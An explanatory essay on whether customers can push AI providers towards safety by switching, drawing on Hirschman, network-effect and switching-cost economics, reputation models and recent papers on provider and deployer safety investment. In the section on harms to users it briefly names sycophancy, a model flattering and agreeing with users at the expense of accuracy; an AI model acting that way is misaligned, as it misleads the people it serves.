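# Can customers discipline AI providers on safety by switching?

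## What it would take for customers to punish an unsafe AI provider

Customers can leave an AI company that behaves unsafely and switch to a rival, but it is an open question whether the risk of losing them makes such companies more careful. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to supply its models to the US Department of War, and angry users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" across Reddit and X (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

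Providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that develop AI models and sell or give access to them. Many of their customers are people using a chatbot. Others are deployers, businesses that build a provider's model into their own products or operations. People have long hoped that customers would make companies behave better. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), a legal analysis that draws lessons from social media, gives the usual reasoning: companies must attract and keep customers, so competition pushes them to align their practices with users' welfare. This reasoning assumes that customers switch, and that providers become safer because customers switch or might. App store and payment records can show that customers switch. It is much harder to show that switching, or the threat of it, makes providers safer, and evidence of switching alone doesn't prove it.

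### Exit and voice

The standard terms come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman's book on how firms and other organisations recover when their quality slips. Dissatisfied customers can exit, by cancelling or buying from somebody else, or use voice, by complaining while remaining customers in the hope of changing how the firm behaves. Exit takes little effort where alternatives exist, but managers who see customers leaving learn only that something is wrong. Voice takes more effort, but customers who complain also give their reasons.

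Hirschman thought a firm could lose customers without improving, as he had seen when the Nigerian railways lost freight to lorries. The shippers who cared most about good service left first, which removed the people most likely to complain, and public money cushioned the lost revenue. He thought a firm recovers best when alert customers leave early enough to warn it and slower ones stay long enough to give it the money and time to fix the problem. He also described markets in which every firm has the same defect. Disappointed customers move from one firm to another, so each firm gains customers that the others lose and has little reason to change.

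Either pattern could appear in AI. A provider funded largely by investors is partly protected from the loss of customers, somewhat as in the Nigerian case, although investors watch user numbers. And if every leading provider skips the same precaution, customers who switch among them don't punish any of them for it.

Customer protest has already changed an AI provider's decision at least once. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, users protested under the tag #Keep4o, and the company brought the model back. In *Up the Stack*, an essay on how AI companies might make lasting profits, Narayanan and Kapur treat the episode as a sign of how attached people become to a model's tone and "personality". The protesters wanted a manner they liked, not a safer model. Customer pressure pushes a provider towards what customers want, so it improves safety only if they want a safer model.

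### The conditions

For exit to discipline a provider on safety, six things have to hold at once.

1. Customers can see that the provider is less safe than its rivals. Even ordinary quality can be hard to judge. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that AI help with writing or judgement-heavy work is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot verify its quality even afterwards, as with much legal advice, and so relies on reputation. Safety is often harder still to observe, because most customers never meet the failure in question.

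2. They care about the difference, enough to give something up for it, such as a more capable model or a lower price.

3. An acceptable rival exists. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to concentrate, since training such a model costs a great deal and running it costs comparatively little. For now there is a choice: Narayanan and Kapur count at least three companies at the frontier, and ChatGPT's share of the assistant market had slipped to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, as Pearl (2026) reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*. But the rival has to be safer as well as good enough.

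4. Leaving costs the customer less than it gains. One departure will hardly change a provider's conduct, so a customer who leaves for the general good pays the whole cost of moving and receives a sliver of the benefit.

5. Enough customers leave for the provider to notice, and to connect the loss with safety. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gained users quickly during the 2026 boycott, yet ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger by Lee's figures.

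6. The provider responds by becoming safer. Advertising may be cheaper, and so may making it harder to leave. Narayanan and Kapur expect providers to build obstacles to switching on purpose, because near-identical models that customers can swap freely leave little room for profit.

The later sections test these conditions, with a different kind of evidence in each.

A customer will leave a provider over a safety failing only after learning of it, caring enough to consider moving, finding an acceptable rival, and judging the move worth the trouble. If half of the remaining customers drop out at each of these four steps, one in sixteen leaves, or about 6%. These fractions are invented, but real ones would multiply in the same way, and a provider that is growing fast might not notice a loss of that size.

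The boycott offers a small test of how a provider responds to pressure from customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company should not have rushed the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. That response went beyond advertising, but customers could not check how much it changed in practice.

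A low rate of switching could mean that customers discipline providers strongly or not at all. A provider that fears losing customers may take precautions early, so that they have no reason to leave. But customers may also stay because they don't know about safety problems or feel unable to switch.

### Safe for whom

People use "unsafe" of AI companies in at least three senses, and the conditions for exit look different in each.

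The most familiar kind of harm is harm to the user, such as when a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice or encourages a delusion. Customers then have a self-interested reason to switch, as they do with unsafe cars or food, provided that they recognise the harm, which is often doubtful. Many users may enjoy a defect like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

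Some harm from AI falls on third parties, who are neither the provider nor its customers. If a fraudster uses a model to write convincing messages, the victim may have no subscription to cancel, and the fraudster has no reason to switch. Other customers lose nothing directly, and may prefer a provider with weaker safeguards if stricter ones make a model refuse some of their legitimate requests. Customers who switch out of self-interest could then reward the less safe company. Economists say that a company does not "internalise" a harm that somebody else bears, and Korinek and Vipra list internalising safety concerns among the jobs of regulation. The claim in *Generative AI as Digital Media* is also narrower than it first appears, because it concerns the welfare of users and not of bystanders.

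A company's governance covers who controls it, whether it keeps its promises, how carefully it tests models before release and which contracts it will sign. Bad governance matters even before it hurts anyone because it predicts harm, including harm from models that do not exist yet. Customers have to judge it from statements and press reports. The 2026 boycott was largely about governance in this sense. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman maintained OpenAI's contract contained the same core safeguards Anthropic had demanded from the Pentagon. Users were therefore choosing between two companies' accounts of their own principles.

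### Who can leave

Free users can leave at any time, and the provider loses no subscription revenue when they do. They still matter because they see advertisements and some later pay. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) mathematically models the trade-off between these two sources of revenue. In its model, free users are exposed to competitors with every query, so stronger competition gives the company more reason to court them as future subscribers. Paying consumers have more direct influence because the provider loses revenue when they cancel, and managers can compare the date of a cancellation with the news. But each subscriber contributes only a tiny share of total revenue.

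Deployers are fewer than individual customers and spend more. A large deployer can bargain before it signs, and Narayanan and Kapur expect experienced purchasing departments to insist on portability, the ability to take their data to another provider in usable form. But some deployers sign contracts over several years or commit to a level of spending in advance, which makes leaving early expensive. Deployers also choose on behalf of other people. A patient who talks to a hospital's chatbot did not choose the model behind it and may not know which company provides it.

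Governments can be the largest customers, and they have powers that no other customer has. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, citing domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that President Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out the company's technology, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating it a supply-chain risk. Even with a presidential order, the government allowed itself six months to switch. It was punishing a provider for keeping restrictions that the provider regarded as safeguards, while app users were leaving OpenAI that same weekend for roughly the opposite reason.

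### What keeps customers where they are

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to someone whose friends all use another one. Network effects also drove the growth of social networks, marketplaces and ride-hailing apps, as PYMNTS's *AI May Redefine What Makes Platforms Competitive* describes.

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by changing provider, regardless of what other people do. Someone who changes banks, for example, has to redirect a salary and a dozen regular payments. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a provider even though a rival would suit them better if moving were free. A saver is locked in if they know another bank pays more interest but stay to avoid the paperwork. Multihoming means using two or more competing providers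 at the same time, as when people keep two ride-hailing apps and compare prices.

Network effects and switching costs are easily confused because both keep people in place. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, distinguishes them using Craigslist, the American classified advertising site. Craigslist has no ratings or reviews and visitors don't need an account, so an individual loses almost nothing by going elsewhere. Yet it took in about $660 million in 2021 with some 50 employees. Buyers and sellers stay because the other group is there, and these strangers have no way to agree to move together. Users of the video-call service Zoom, by contrast, mostly talk to people they already know, so they can agree to hold the next call somewhere else.

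Data can produce a similar feedback loop without any contact between users. More use yields more data, which improves the product and attracts more use. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of learning from data. A company can pool what it learns from all its customers, as a search engine does with clicks, which improves the product for everyone and resembles a network effect. It can also learn from one customer's repeated use, which improves the product only for that customer and raises their switching cost.

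The strength of the pooled kind of learning is still disputed. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper on competition in AI, describes data loops as one reason why platforms that already had most of the users in earlier online markets became hard to dislodge, even when a competitor had a better product. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) replies that economists have published few actual studies of the effect and found little evidence for it. For AI models, the loop mostly doesn't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapur call the version that would train on business customers' data "as-yet-unrealized", because those customers have been wary of letting providers use it.

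A chatbot is therefore easier to leave than a social network. Someone who leaves a social network without their friends loses their company, but a new chatbot works just as well if nobody the user knows has switched to it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how people judge AI assistants, cites an earlier prediction by Bommasani and colleagues that the AI market would have low switching costs, minimal network effects and models that quickly become alike, unlike markets for information goods, which are usually concentrated.

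The prediction fits a bare model better than the products now built around models. Many chatbots remember their users, and a year's worth of memories does not transfer automatically to another provider. *The Memory Wars* (2025) likens leaving to "a cognitive amputation", though this is a metaphor rather than a measurement. Lee noted that Anthropic had released a tool for importing memories by the time of the boycott. The problem is larger for businesses. Hagiu points to companies with a customised ChatGPT, which improves as their employees use it, and asks whether a company that leaves could take the activity logs, since they contain the provider's data as well as the company's.

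AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may remove part of this burden. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes the specific tasks involved in switching, such as moving records or testing connections between programs, from the difficulty of getting many people to switch together. Agents can take over the tasks, but coordination is much harder to automate. Chatbots need little coordination between users, so agents could handle most of what makes leaving one difficult.

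Agents also make multihoming easier, though chatbot users hardly need the help, since opening a second free account takes a minute. Trying a safer rival therefore takes less effort, but exit becomes a weaker signal. When a customer moves most of their questions to another chatbot and keeps the old account for the rest, the first provider sees a dip in usage, with no cancellation and no stated reason.

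## Economic theory: why customers stay with a provider they would rather leave

Since the 1980s, economists have modelled customers who stay with a worse product, mostly with telephones, computers and bank accounts in mind. Most of their models isolate either network effects or switching costs, but a simple decision rule for one user includes both.

Suppose a user is deciding whether to leave a provider for a safer rival. Let s be the value the user puts on the extra safety, q the rival's advantage in other kinds of quality (negative if the rival is worse), k the switching cost, n the strength of the network effect and m the share of the user's contacts who have already left. Everything except m is in the same unit, such as dollars over a year. By staying, the user keeps the contacts who remain, worth n(1 − m). By leaving, the user joins the contacts who have gone, worth nm. The difference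 is n(1 − 2m), so the user leaves if

s + q − k ≥ n(1 − 2m).

A user might value the rival's safety at 6 and find the rival slightly worse in other ways, so that q is −1. If the switching cost is 3, the left side is 2. With a strong network effect of 10, the user leaves only after 40% of their contacts have left, but with a weak one of 1, the user leaves even if none have. If the switching cost is 8 and the network effect stays at 1, the left side is −3 and the right side never falls below −1, so the user stays even if all their contacts have left.

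| Network effect (n) | Switching cost (k) | Share of contacts who must leave first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | None |
| 10 | 8 | 65% |
| 1 | 8 | The user never leaves |

If all the contacts move together, each of them has the same company after the move as before, so the network effect drops out, leaving s + q − k. With a switching cost of 3, everyone gains 2 by moving, and the only obstacle is getting them to move at the same time. With a switching cost of 8, everyone loses 3. A strong network effect can still make users switch in that case, because a user whose friends have mostly left would rather bear the switching cost than stay behind, but the whole group ends up worse off than if nobody had moved. Coordination can therefore undo a network effect but not an individual switching cost, which somebody has to reduce directly.

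Whether a user leaves also depends heavily on s, which counts safety only as far as the user cares about it. If the danger falls mostly on third parties and the user values avoiding it at 2 instead of 6, even the user with the weak network effect and the low switching cost never leaves.

### Expectations and network effects

The rule takes as given how many contacts have left. In practice, people also choose a product by guessing what others will choose. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analyzes the consequences. It distinguishes direct network effects, where a telephone becomes more useful because more people own one, from indirect effects, where a popular computer attracts more software.

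In Katz and Shapiro's model, consumers first form expectations about how many people will buy each brand. Firms then decide how much to sell, taking those expectations as fixed, and consumers buy. Each consumer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that person without any other users and v(y) is the extra value of a network with y expected members. The model includes only outcomes in which the expectations come true.

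Several outcomes can pass that test at once. If the brands don't work with each other, there is always an outcome in which all the firms share the market equally. If the network effect is strong enough, there are also outcomes in which one firm makes all the sales. (The exact condition is v(A) ≥ A, where A is what the keenest buyer would pay for a product that nobody else used.) Since the firms all have the same costs and their products differ only in the size of their networks, any of them could dominate simply because consumers expect it to.

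This puts a safer rival at a disadvantage in a market with strong network effects, because customers may agree that it is safer and still expect everyone else to stay away. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that all consumers hold the same expectations and that the whole market happens in a single period, so nobody has a history with any firm. The model therefore shows that dominance can sustain itself, but it does not show where the expectations come from or how large a safety advantage would overturn them.

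Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a long survey of the field, write that one common source of expectations is history, since people expect last year's leader to lead again. They also describe a more troubling case, in which buyers know that one firm could win the market back whenever it chose by offering the highest quality. Buyers may then all sensibly choose that firm even if it never delivers that quality. Similarly, an AI provider with a reputation for being able to build the best and safest models might keep its customers without building them.

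Making products compatible removes much of the problem, because a customer who changes brand stays on the same network. Katz and Shapiro found that full compatibility has only one possible outcome, in which the firms share the market equally and sell more in total. Large firms and firms with strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society, because they lose market share to smaller rivals. The largest firms can veto an industry standard, which every participating firm must agree to, but one firm can build an adapter alone. Anthropic's tool for importing a user's memories from another chatbot resembles an adapter because one firm can build it alone, although it lowers an individual switching cost rather than connecting networks.

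### Waiting for others to go first

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that an inferior standard does not trap adopters who have identical preferences and complete information. If they choose one after another, the last will pick the better standard if all the others have. The second-last can foresee this and picks it too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. With incomplete information this reasoning can fail, and everyone may stay with the worse standard even though they would all be better off switching.

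The argument also holds only if each user has a single chance to move. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, 2021) models users who can decline a chance and move later. A very large number of identical users start on an incumbent platform, and each occasionally gets a chance to migrate, perhaps by seeing an advertisement or hearing from a friend. There are no switching costs, and each user expects the others to accept every chance, which is the belief most favourable to migration. Migration can still fail because the first people to arrive would find the new platform nearly empty. Each would rather wait until others have moved, so it is possible that nobody moves.

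More opportunities to leave make this worse. Someone with one chance to move has to weigh a few months on a nearly empty platform against staying on the old one for good, but someone who can leave at any time loses little by waiting. In the extreme case, where users can move at any time after they first hear of the rival, they migrate only if the rival would be better even with nobody else on it. So a right to cancel at any time can help the incumbent where network effects are strong. To get this result, Biglaiser and colleagues rule out an agreement among users to leave together on a later date, which is what boycott organisers try to arrange.

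Whether users can migrate also depends on how they hear about the rival. In the earlier example, the rival is worth 6 more for safety and 1 less for other quality, so it is better by 5 if we ignore the switching cost. Suppose the network effect is 10 on both platforms. If users are patient and hear of the rival through steady advertising, a migration can happen whenever the rival is better at all. If they hear of it only from people who have already moved, it has to be better by the full 10, because the first movers would be alone for a very long time. With word of mouth ten times as strong as advertising, the formula in the paper gives a threshold of about 3.7, so an advantage of 5 would be enough. These users look ahead, unlike the user in the simple rule, who counts only the contacts who have already moved and would never go first. The formula only shows when a migration is possible. Unless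 the rival is better even with no other users, everybody staying put is also an equilibrium.

Multihoming, or using both platforms at once, reduces the incumbent's advantage because early movers can keep using the old platform, but it doesn't eliminate that advantage. In one version of the model, users keep both accounts until enough others have joined the new platform, then all drop the old one at once. A small limit on places at the new platform can also help it, because people who fear being shut out have a reason to join quickly.

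Real users differ in how much they care about safety, and Biglaiser and colleagues have a version of their model in which some users are eager to switch and others are reluctant. If the eager group is large enough and the reluctant group only mildly prefers the incumbent, the eager users leave first and the others follow. Suppose 30% of users are eager and the network effect is again 10. Once all the eager users have left, the rival's larger network offsets a dislike of it worth up to 3. Reluctant users who dislike the rival by 2 will follow, provided it is better on average across all users. Those who dislike it by 4 never will, and the eager users will leave without them only if the rival is better for the eager users by more than 7. In that case, the incumbent would be left with the customers who care least about safety, much as the Nigerian railways lost their most demanding shippers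 in Hirschman's account.

The European Commission has already relied on the threat of such departures. When Microsoft bought GitHub, a site where programmers share and work on code, in 2018, the Commission considered whether Microsoft might degrade the service to favour its own tools. It approved the purchase partly because developers were, in its words, "willing and able to switch to other platforms". Biglaiser and colleagues find this reasonable, because programmers probably learn about alternatives from news sites and message boards. Many programmers read these at once, so they argue that these sources work more like advertising than word of mouth.

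Most chatbot users have little reason to wait for others, so for them the switching cost is the larger obstacle.

### Switching costs: a bargain first, a worse deal later

The basic model of switching costs in Farrell and Klemperer has two identical firms, one customer and two periods. If serving the customer costs a firm $10 in each period and changing firms costs the customer $3, the firm that made the first sale can charge just under $13 in the second period, because a rival's price of $10 would come to $13 with the switching cost. Both firms expect this, so they compete for the first sale by cutting their price to $7. In general, the price is the firm's cost minus the switching cost in the first period and its cost plus the switching cost in the second. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs".

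The customer pays $20 in total, the same as with no switching cost. Being locked in does no harm in this simplest case, because the introductory discount offsets the higher price the firm charges later. But small changes to the assumptions can overturn this result. Firms may be unable to cut introductory prices far enough, since a price of zero attracts people who never intend to stay. They may also spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts. Customers are then worse off, even if competition leaves the firms no better off.

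Farrell and Klemperer note that firms can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices, and that future quality is hard to contract for. The same logic applies to safety. A customer with a switching cost of $3 will tolerate any fall in safety that they value at less than $3, so a provider can reduce safety up to that point without losing them. If the harm falls on third parties, the early discount doesn't compensate them, because it went to the customer.

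The survey's models also assume that consumers know the quality of every product before they buy. This assumption matters more for safety than for most other aspects of quality. A customer who foresees later cuts to safety can demand a larger discount or choose another provider at the start, but one who cannot observe it will do neither.

Switching costs can also work against the incumbent. If a firm has to charge old and new customers the same price, raising it to exploit the old ones makes it harder to attract new ones. The larger its existing base, the more it gains from a high price, so a large firm tends to price high and leave new customers to smaller rivals (the "fat cat" effect). In the standard models, market shares then drift back towards a steady level, and one firm takes over only if economies of scale or something similar push the other way. Small entrants that serve only new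 customers do well, but a rival that needs to win over the incumbent's existing customers has a much harder time. This effect could give locked-in AI customers some protection. A provider can easily offer newcomers a discount, but it usually serves the same model to everyone, so cutting safety to exploit old customers would put off new ones who care about safety and can see the cut. This protection fades as the market stops growing and fewer new customers arrive.

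Switching costs can be large even without technical barriers. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that American households behaved as if changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Like most of the estimates they review, it assumes that shoppers ignore the future effects of their choices, even though the theory is about those effects. They also distinguish learning costs from transaction costs. Someone who has learned to use two chatbots can switch between them freely, but someone who has to transfer records must do so with every switch.

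### When the product learns from its users

Data can keep customers with a provider in both of these ways. Hagiu and Wright model two firms that compete over an unlimited number of periods. The value of each firm's product has a fixed part and a part that grows with the data the firm has collected. When a firm pools its users' data, winning customers in one period makes it easier to win customers later.

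Even so, the firm with more data today can lose. Suppose two products are otherwise equal. The incumbent's data add 5 to the value of its product and can never add more. The entrant has no data yet, but its data could eventually add 8. If both firms give enough weight to future profits, the entrant wins, because it can afford to undercut the incumbent until it has gathered enough data. In the basic model, the winner is always the firm that creates more value in the long run.

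That result depends on prices. If both products must be free, the entrant cannot pay customers to put up with its early weakness. Customers then compare 5 with 0 and stay with the incumbent. Free chatbots are close to this case, although a rival can still offer extras such as higher usage limits. The model also assumes that customers are fully informed and have the same tastes, so one firm serves the whole market in each period.

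When a product learns only from one customer's repeated use, k in the simple rule rises every month that the customer stays. Hagiu and Wright find that this is the less profitable kind of learning. Customers who look ahead know that a stronger rival would get them better prices later, so the winning firm has to offer them more to keep them now.

Pooled data alone don't create a coordination problem, because each customer can buy whichever product is better today and switch tomorrow. A coordination problem arises when the product improves while people are still using it, or when it learns both from each customer's own use and from everyone's pooled data. In the second case, customers expect to become attached to whichever product they pick, so they want the one that others will go on improving. Hagiu and Wright (*Data-enabled learning*) think this gives Google a real network effect in search,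 although switching to Bing is free. An AI assistant that remembers its user and also trains on everybody's conversations would fit the same description. In a later article for the consultancy Oxera, however, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

In their model, forcing the incumbent to share its data often helps customers, but it can also hurt them. An entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to compete for customers now, which lets the incumbent charge more in the meantime. Customers are harmed when the entrant's product is good enough to compete strongly with the incumbent's but not quite good enough to win without the data.

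*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea of a data feedback loop to AI providers. In its model, a firm's stock of useful data grows in proportion to the use of its AI, at a rate η, and loses value at a rate μ as users' questions change. If the ratio η/μ is below a threshold, an early lead fades and several firms survive. Above the threshold, a small lead grows until one firm has the whole market. A single winner becomes more likely when users respond strongly to differences in capability, when data contribute a lot to capability and when returns to scale are high.

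The qualitative idea is plausible, since an incumbent has less of a head start when old data quickly lose their value. But the threshold doesn't hold up well. In a steady state, the stock of data equals η/μ times usage, and substituting this into the paper's formula cancels the ratio, because collecting data faster helps every firm in proportion and leaves their relative positions unchanged. With the paper's baseline values for four firms, the destabilising side of the formula is then about 1.6 and the stabilising side is 0.6. This implies a single winner, although Zhang and Zhang describe the baseline as stable. The stabilising term is also odd, because it represents the faster loss of value that a firm suffers when it falls behind. That should widen a gap between firms, and in their simulation it helps drive the laggards out. The model is therefore weak evidence about whether the AI market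 will tip, and it is not a reliable guide to where the tipping point lies.

Its customers also choose a provider based only on capability, price and random differences in taste. A provider that moved money from capability to safety would therefore lose users to its rivals, along with the data those users generate.

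## Economic theory: whether competing firms invest in safety

A provider can win customers by spending on safety only if customers can tell that it has. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows what happens when buyers can't judge quality, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are good and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find the offer too low and keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less.

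The same could happen to chatbots. Suppose a carefully tested chatbot costs $12 per user per month to provide and a carelessly tested one costs $6, while users would pay $14 for the first and $7 for the second. If half the chatbots on sale are carefully tested and users can't tell which, they will pay $10.50 for either kind. Careful providers lose $1.50 on every user, so they give up careful testing or close. Users come to expect carelessly tested chatbots and pay $7. Being able to switch doesn't help them, because they can't tell which rival tests carefully.

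Unlike Akerlof's car owners, who sell once, an AI provider sells to the same people every month, which gives it a reason to be honest. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out how strong that reason has to be. A firm can charge for careful work, skimp on it and keep the savings until customers find out and leave. It stays honest if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the savings. That requires a price above cost, since a firm that only breaks even loses no profit when its customers leave.

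In the chatbot example, skimping saves $6 per user per month. Suppose users leave for good once they find out, and the provider discounts future profit at 1% a month. If users find out after one month, a profit margin of 6 cents per user per month is enough to deter skimping. If they find out after two years, the margin has to be about $1.62. If they take more than about 29 months, the price would have to exceed $14, which is more than users would pay.

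Fierce price competition can therefore make firms less careful. *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which reputation gives rival firms a reason to invest in safety. When the firms' products become more alike, each gains less from protecting its reputation. The same would be true of AI providers whose models are nearly identical. Klein and Leffler thought firms would compete in another way, by spending on brands and other assets that become worthless if customers leave. Customers can take this spending as a sign that the firm has something to lose.

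### Whether to keep a safety programme

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to keep a safety programme that costs C a year and prevents one kind of failure. Without the programme, there is a chance p each year that the failure happens and becomes public. A share x of customers would then leave, and M is the profit the provider would lose if all of them left. A provider that cares only about profit keeps the programme if

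p × x × M ≥ C.

Let p be 0.2 and C be $110 million. The table compares a contested provider, whose customers can leave easily, with two locked-in providers. All the figures are invented.

| Provider | Customers who would leave (x) | Profit at stake (M) | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 30% | $2 billion | $120 million | Keeps the programme |
| Locked-in | 5% | $10 billion | $100 million | Cuts it |
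| Locked-in, more profitable | 5% | $15 billion | $150 million | Keeps it |

Fewer customers leave a locked-in provider, but each one may be worth more, since the provider can charge more when switching is hard. With x at 5%, the provider keeps the programme once the profit at stake reaches $11 billion. Lock-in can therefore make a provider more or less careful, depending on whether it raises M by more than it lowers x.

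These decisions also depend on how effective the programme is. If it only halves the chance of a failure, it saves half as much, and all three providers cut it. They would also cut it if only half as many failures became known. x falls if customers believe every rival would have failed in the same way.

Harm to third parties affects the provider's decision only if it leads customers to leave, which would raise x. Suppose the failure would also cost bystanders $1 billion. Preventing it would be worth at least $200 million a year to them, nearly twice what the programme costs, but the locked-in provider with $10 billion at stake would still cut the programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images as an example of harm to third parties.

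A court can make the provider pay for harm to third parties. If the provider had to pay $50 million of the $1 billion, its expected loss would rise from $100 million to $110 million, just enough for it to keep the programme. *Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2010) argues that legal liability also makes reputation work better. When customers punish a firm through the market, both they and the firm lose something, and liability reduces that loss.

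### Deployers and the provider behind them

A deployer puts its own name on a product, so it may suffer for a failure in someone else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When such accidents happen, the deployers face fines or lose reputation, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

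The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the provider for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to add to the provider's safety work.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Each company looks ahead to the later steps when it chooses. Tsoy measures safety investment by the amount of data a company collects for safety training, and a deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

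c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the extra cost from accidents, and N is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents become rarer as N grows. If β is 1, doubling N halves the extra cost. A deployer's own data, k, count in full. The provider's data, n, count for less because they are less relevant to the deployer's business. How well they carry over is measured by ρ, which is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the deployer's own.

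Each deployer adds data until another example would cost more than it saves, which gives it a target for N. Suppose the target is 100. If the provider's data count for 60, the deployer adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the deployer adds only 20, so the finished product is no safer. It becomes safer only once the provider's contribution exceeds 100.

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from rivals. Those captured sales are a gain for the deployer but not for the industry as a whole. Suppose five deployers sell similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical) and β is 1. By the paper's formulas, each deployer then gains 3.7 times as much from cutting its costs as the industry does,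 and its target is about 1.9 times the level that would maximise industry profit.

However, more competitors don't necessarily mean more safety. In the same example, going from two deployers to five lowers each one's target by about 20%. Safety training is a one-off investment that lowers the cost of every sale, and a deployer with a smaller share of the market has fewer sales to spread it over. In the traditional analysis of product safety, the number of competitors makes no difference. Tsoy's "too much" safety also needs careful interpretation, because the main benchmarks are the industry's profit and a measure of welfare that excludes direct harm to consumers from accidents.

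The provider may invest too little in safety because it negotiates its fee after it has spent the money. Safety work makes the model more valuable to deployers, but the provider pays the whole cost and receives only part of the added value, depending on its bargaining power. Suppose it receives half, ρ is 0.5 and deployers pay by subscription. Then, while deployers are still adding their own data, the provider collects a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry.

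This shortfall doesn't always make the finished products less safe. If deployers would add data even when the provider invested the amount that is best for the industry as a whole, they make up the whole shortfall, but several companies each pay for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the provider does so much that deployers add nothing, the products are only as safe as the provider makes them. In that case, the provider has less incentive to invest because it receives only part of the value it creates, but more incentive because competition makes deployers willing to pay more for safety.

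The main model has a single provider, so it can't show whether deployers discipline providers by switching. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and finds that fees fall but safety investment stays the same. Deployers that can turn to another provider can bargain for a lower fee, but the provider still receives the same fraction of any extra value it creates through safety. Tsoy assigns deployers to providers before anyone invests, at random in the simplest version, so providers can't compete for deployers by being safer.

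Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk. The paper models errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become rarer with more training data, and it assumes that extra safety data never make an AI model less useful.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also models a provider that moves first and a deployer that builds on its work, but the two agree in advance how to share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds. With the paper's example values and an equal split, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

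Suppose a regulator now requires the deployer's product to reach 0.40, which it already exceeds. The provider can stop investing, because the deployer will have to reach 0.40 alone. The provider's profit rises to 0.20, the deployer's falls to 0.04, and the product is less safe than without the rule.

Rules for both companies can prevent this. If the provider has to reach 0.50 and the deployer 1.00, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without rules. Both would have liked to invest more from the start, but each paid the full cost of its own work for half the revenue, and neither could be sure the other would keep a promise to do more. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

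Tsoy finds no backfiring, and two differences between the models help explain why. Tsoy's deployers have a target, so when a provider does less, they do more, and they pay the provider a lower fee because they have more work to pay for. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a deployer without a binding rule adds the same amount of work however much the provider has done, and the provider's share of revenue stays fixed even if it leaves all the work to the deployer. A provider's incentives can therefore depend on contract details that customers never see.

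Both models also assume that safety brings a financial benefit, through higher revenue in one and savings for deployers in the other. Neither accounts for how customers or deployers would recognise a safer AI model, which is the problem Akerlof described.

### When safety slows a company down

Improving safety can reduce performance or take time, as well as cost money. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) model an incumbent and a new company that compete on performance. Each company's reputation suffers if its model falls below a safety threshold, which is stricter for the incumbent because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Both companies decide how to divide their training data between performance and safety. Because these goals partly conflict, the incumbent has to give up some performance, and no amount of extra data fully makes up for the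 loss.

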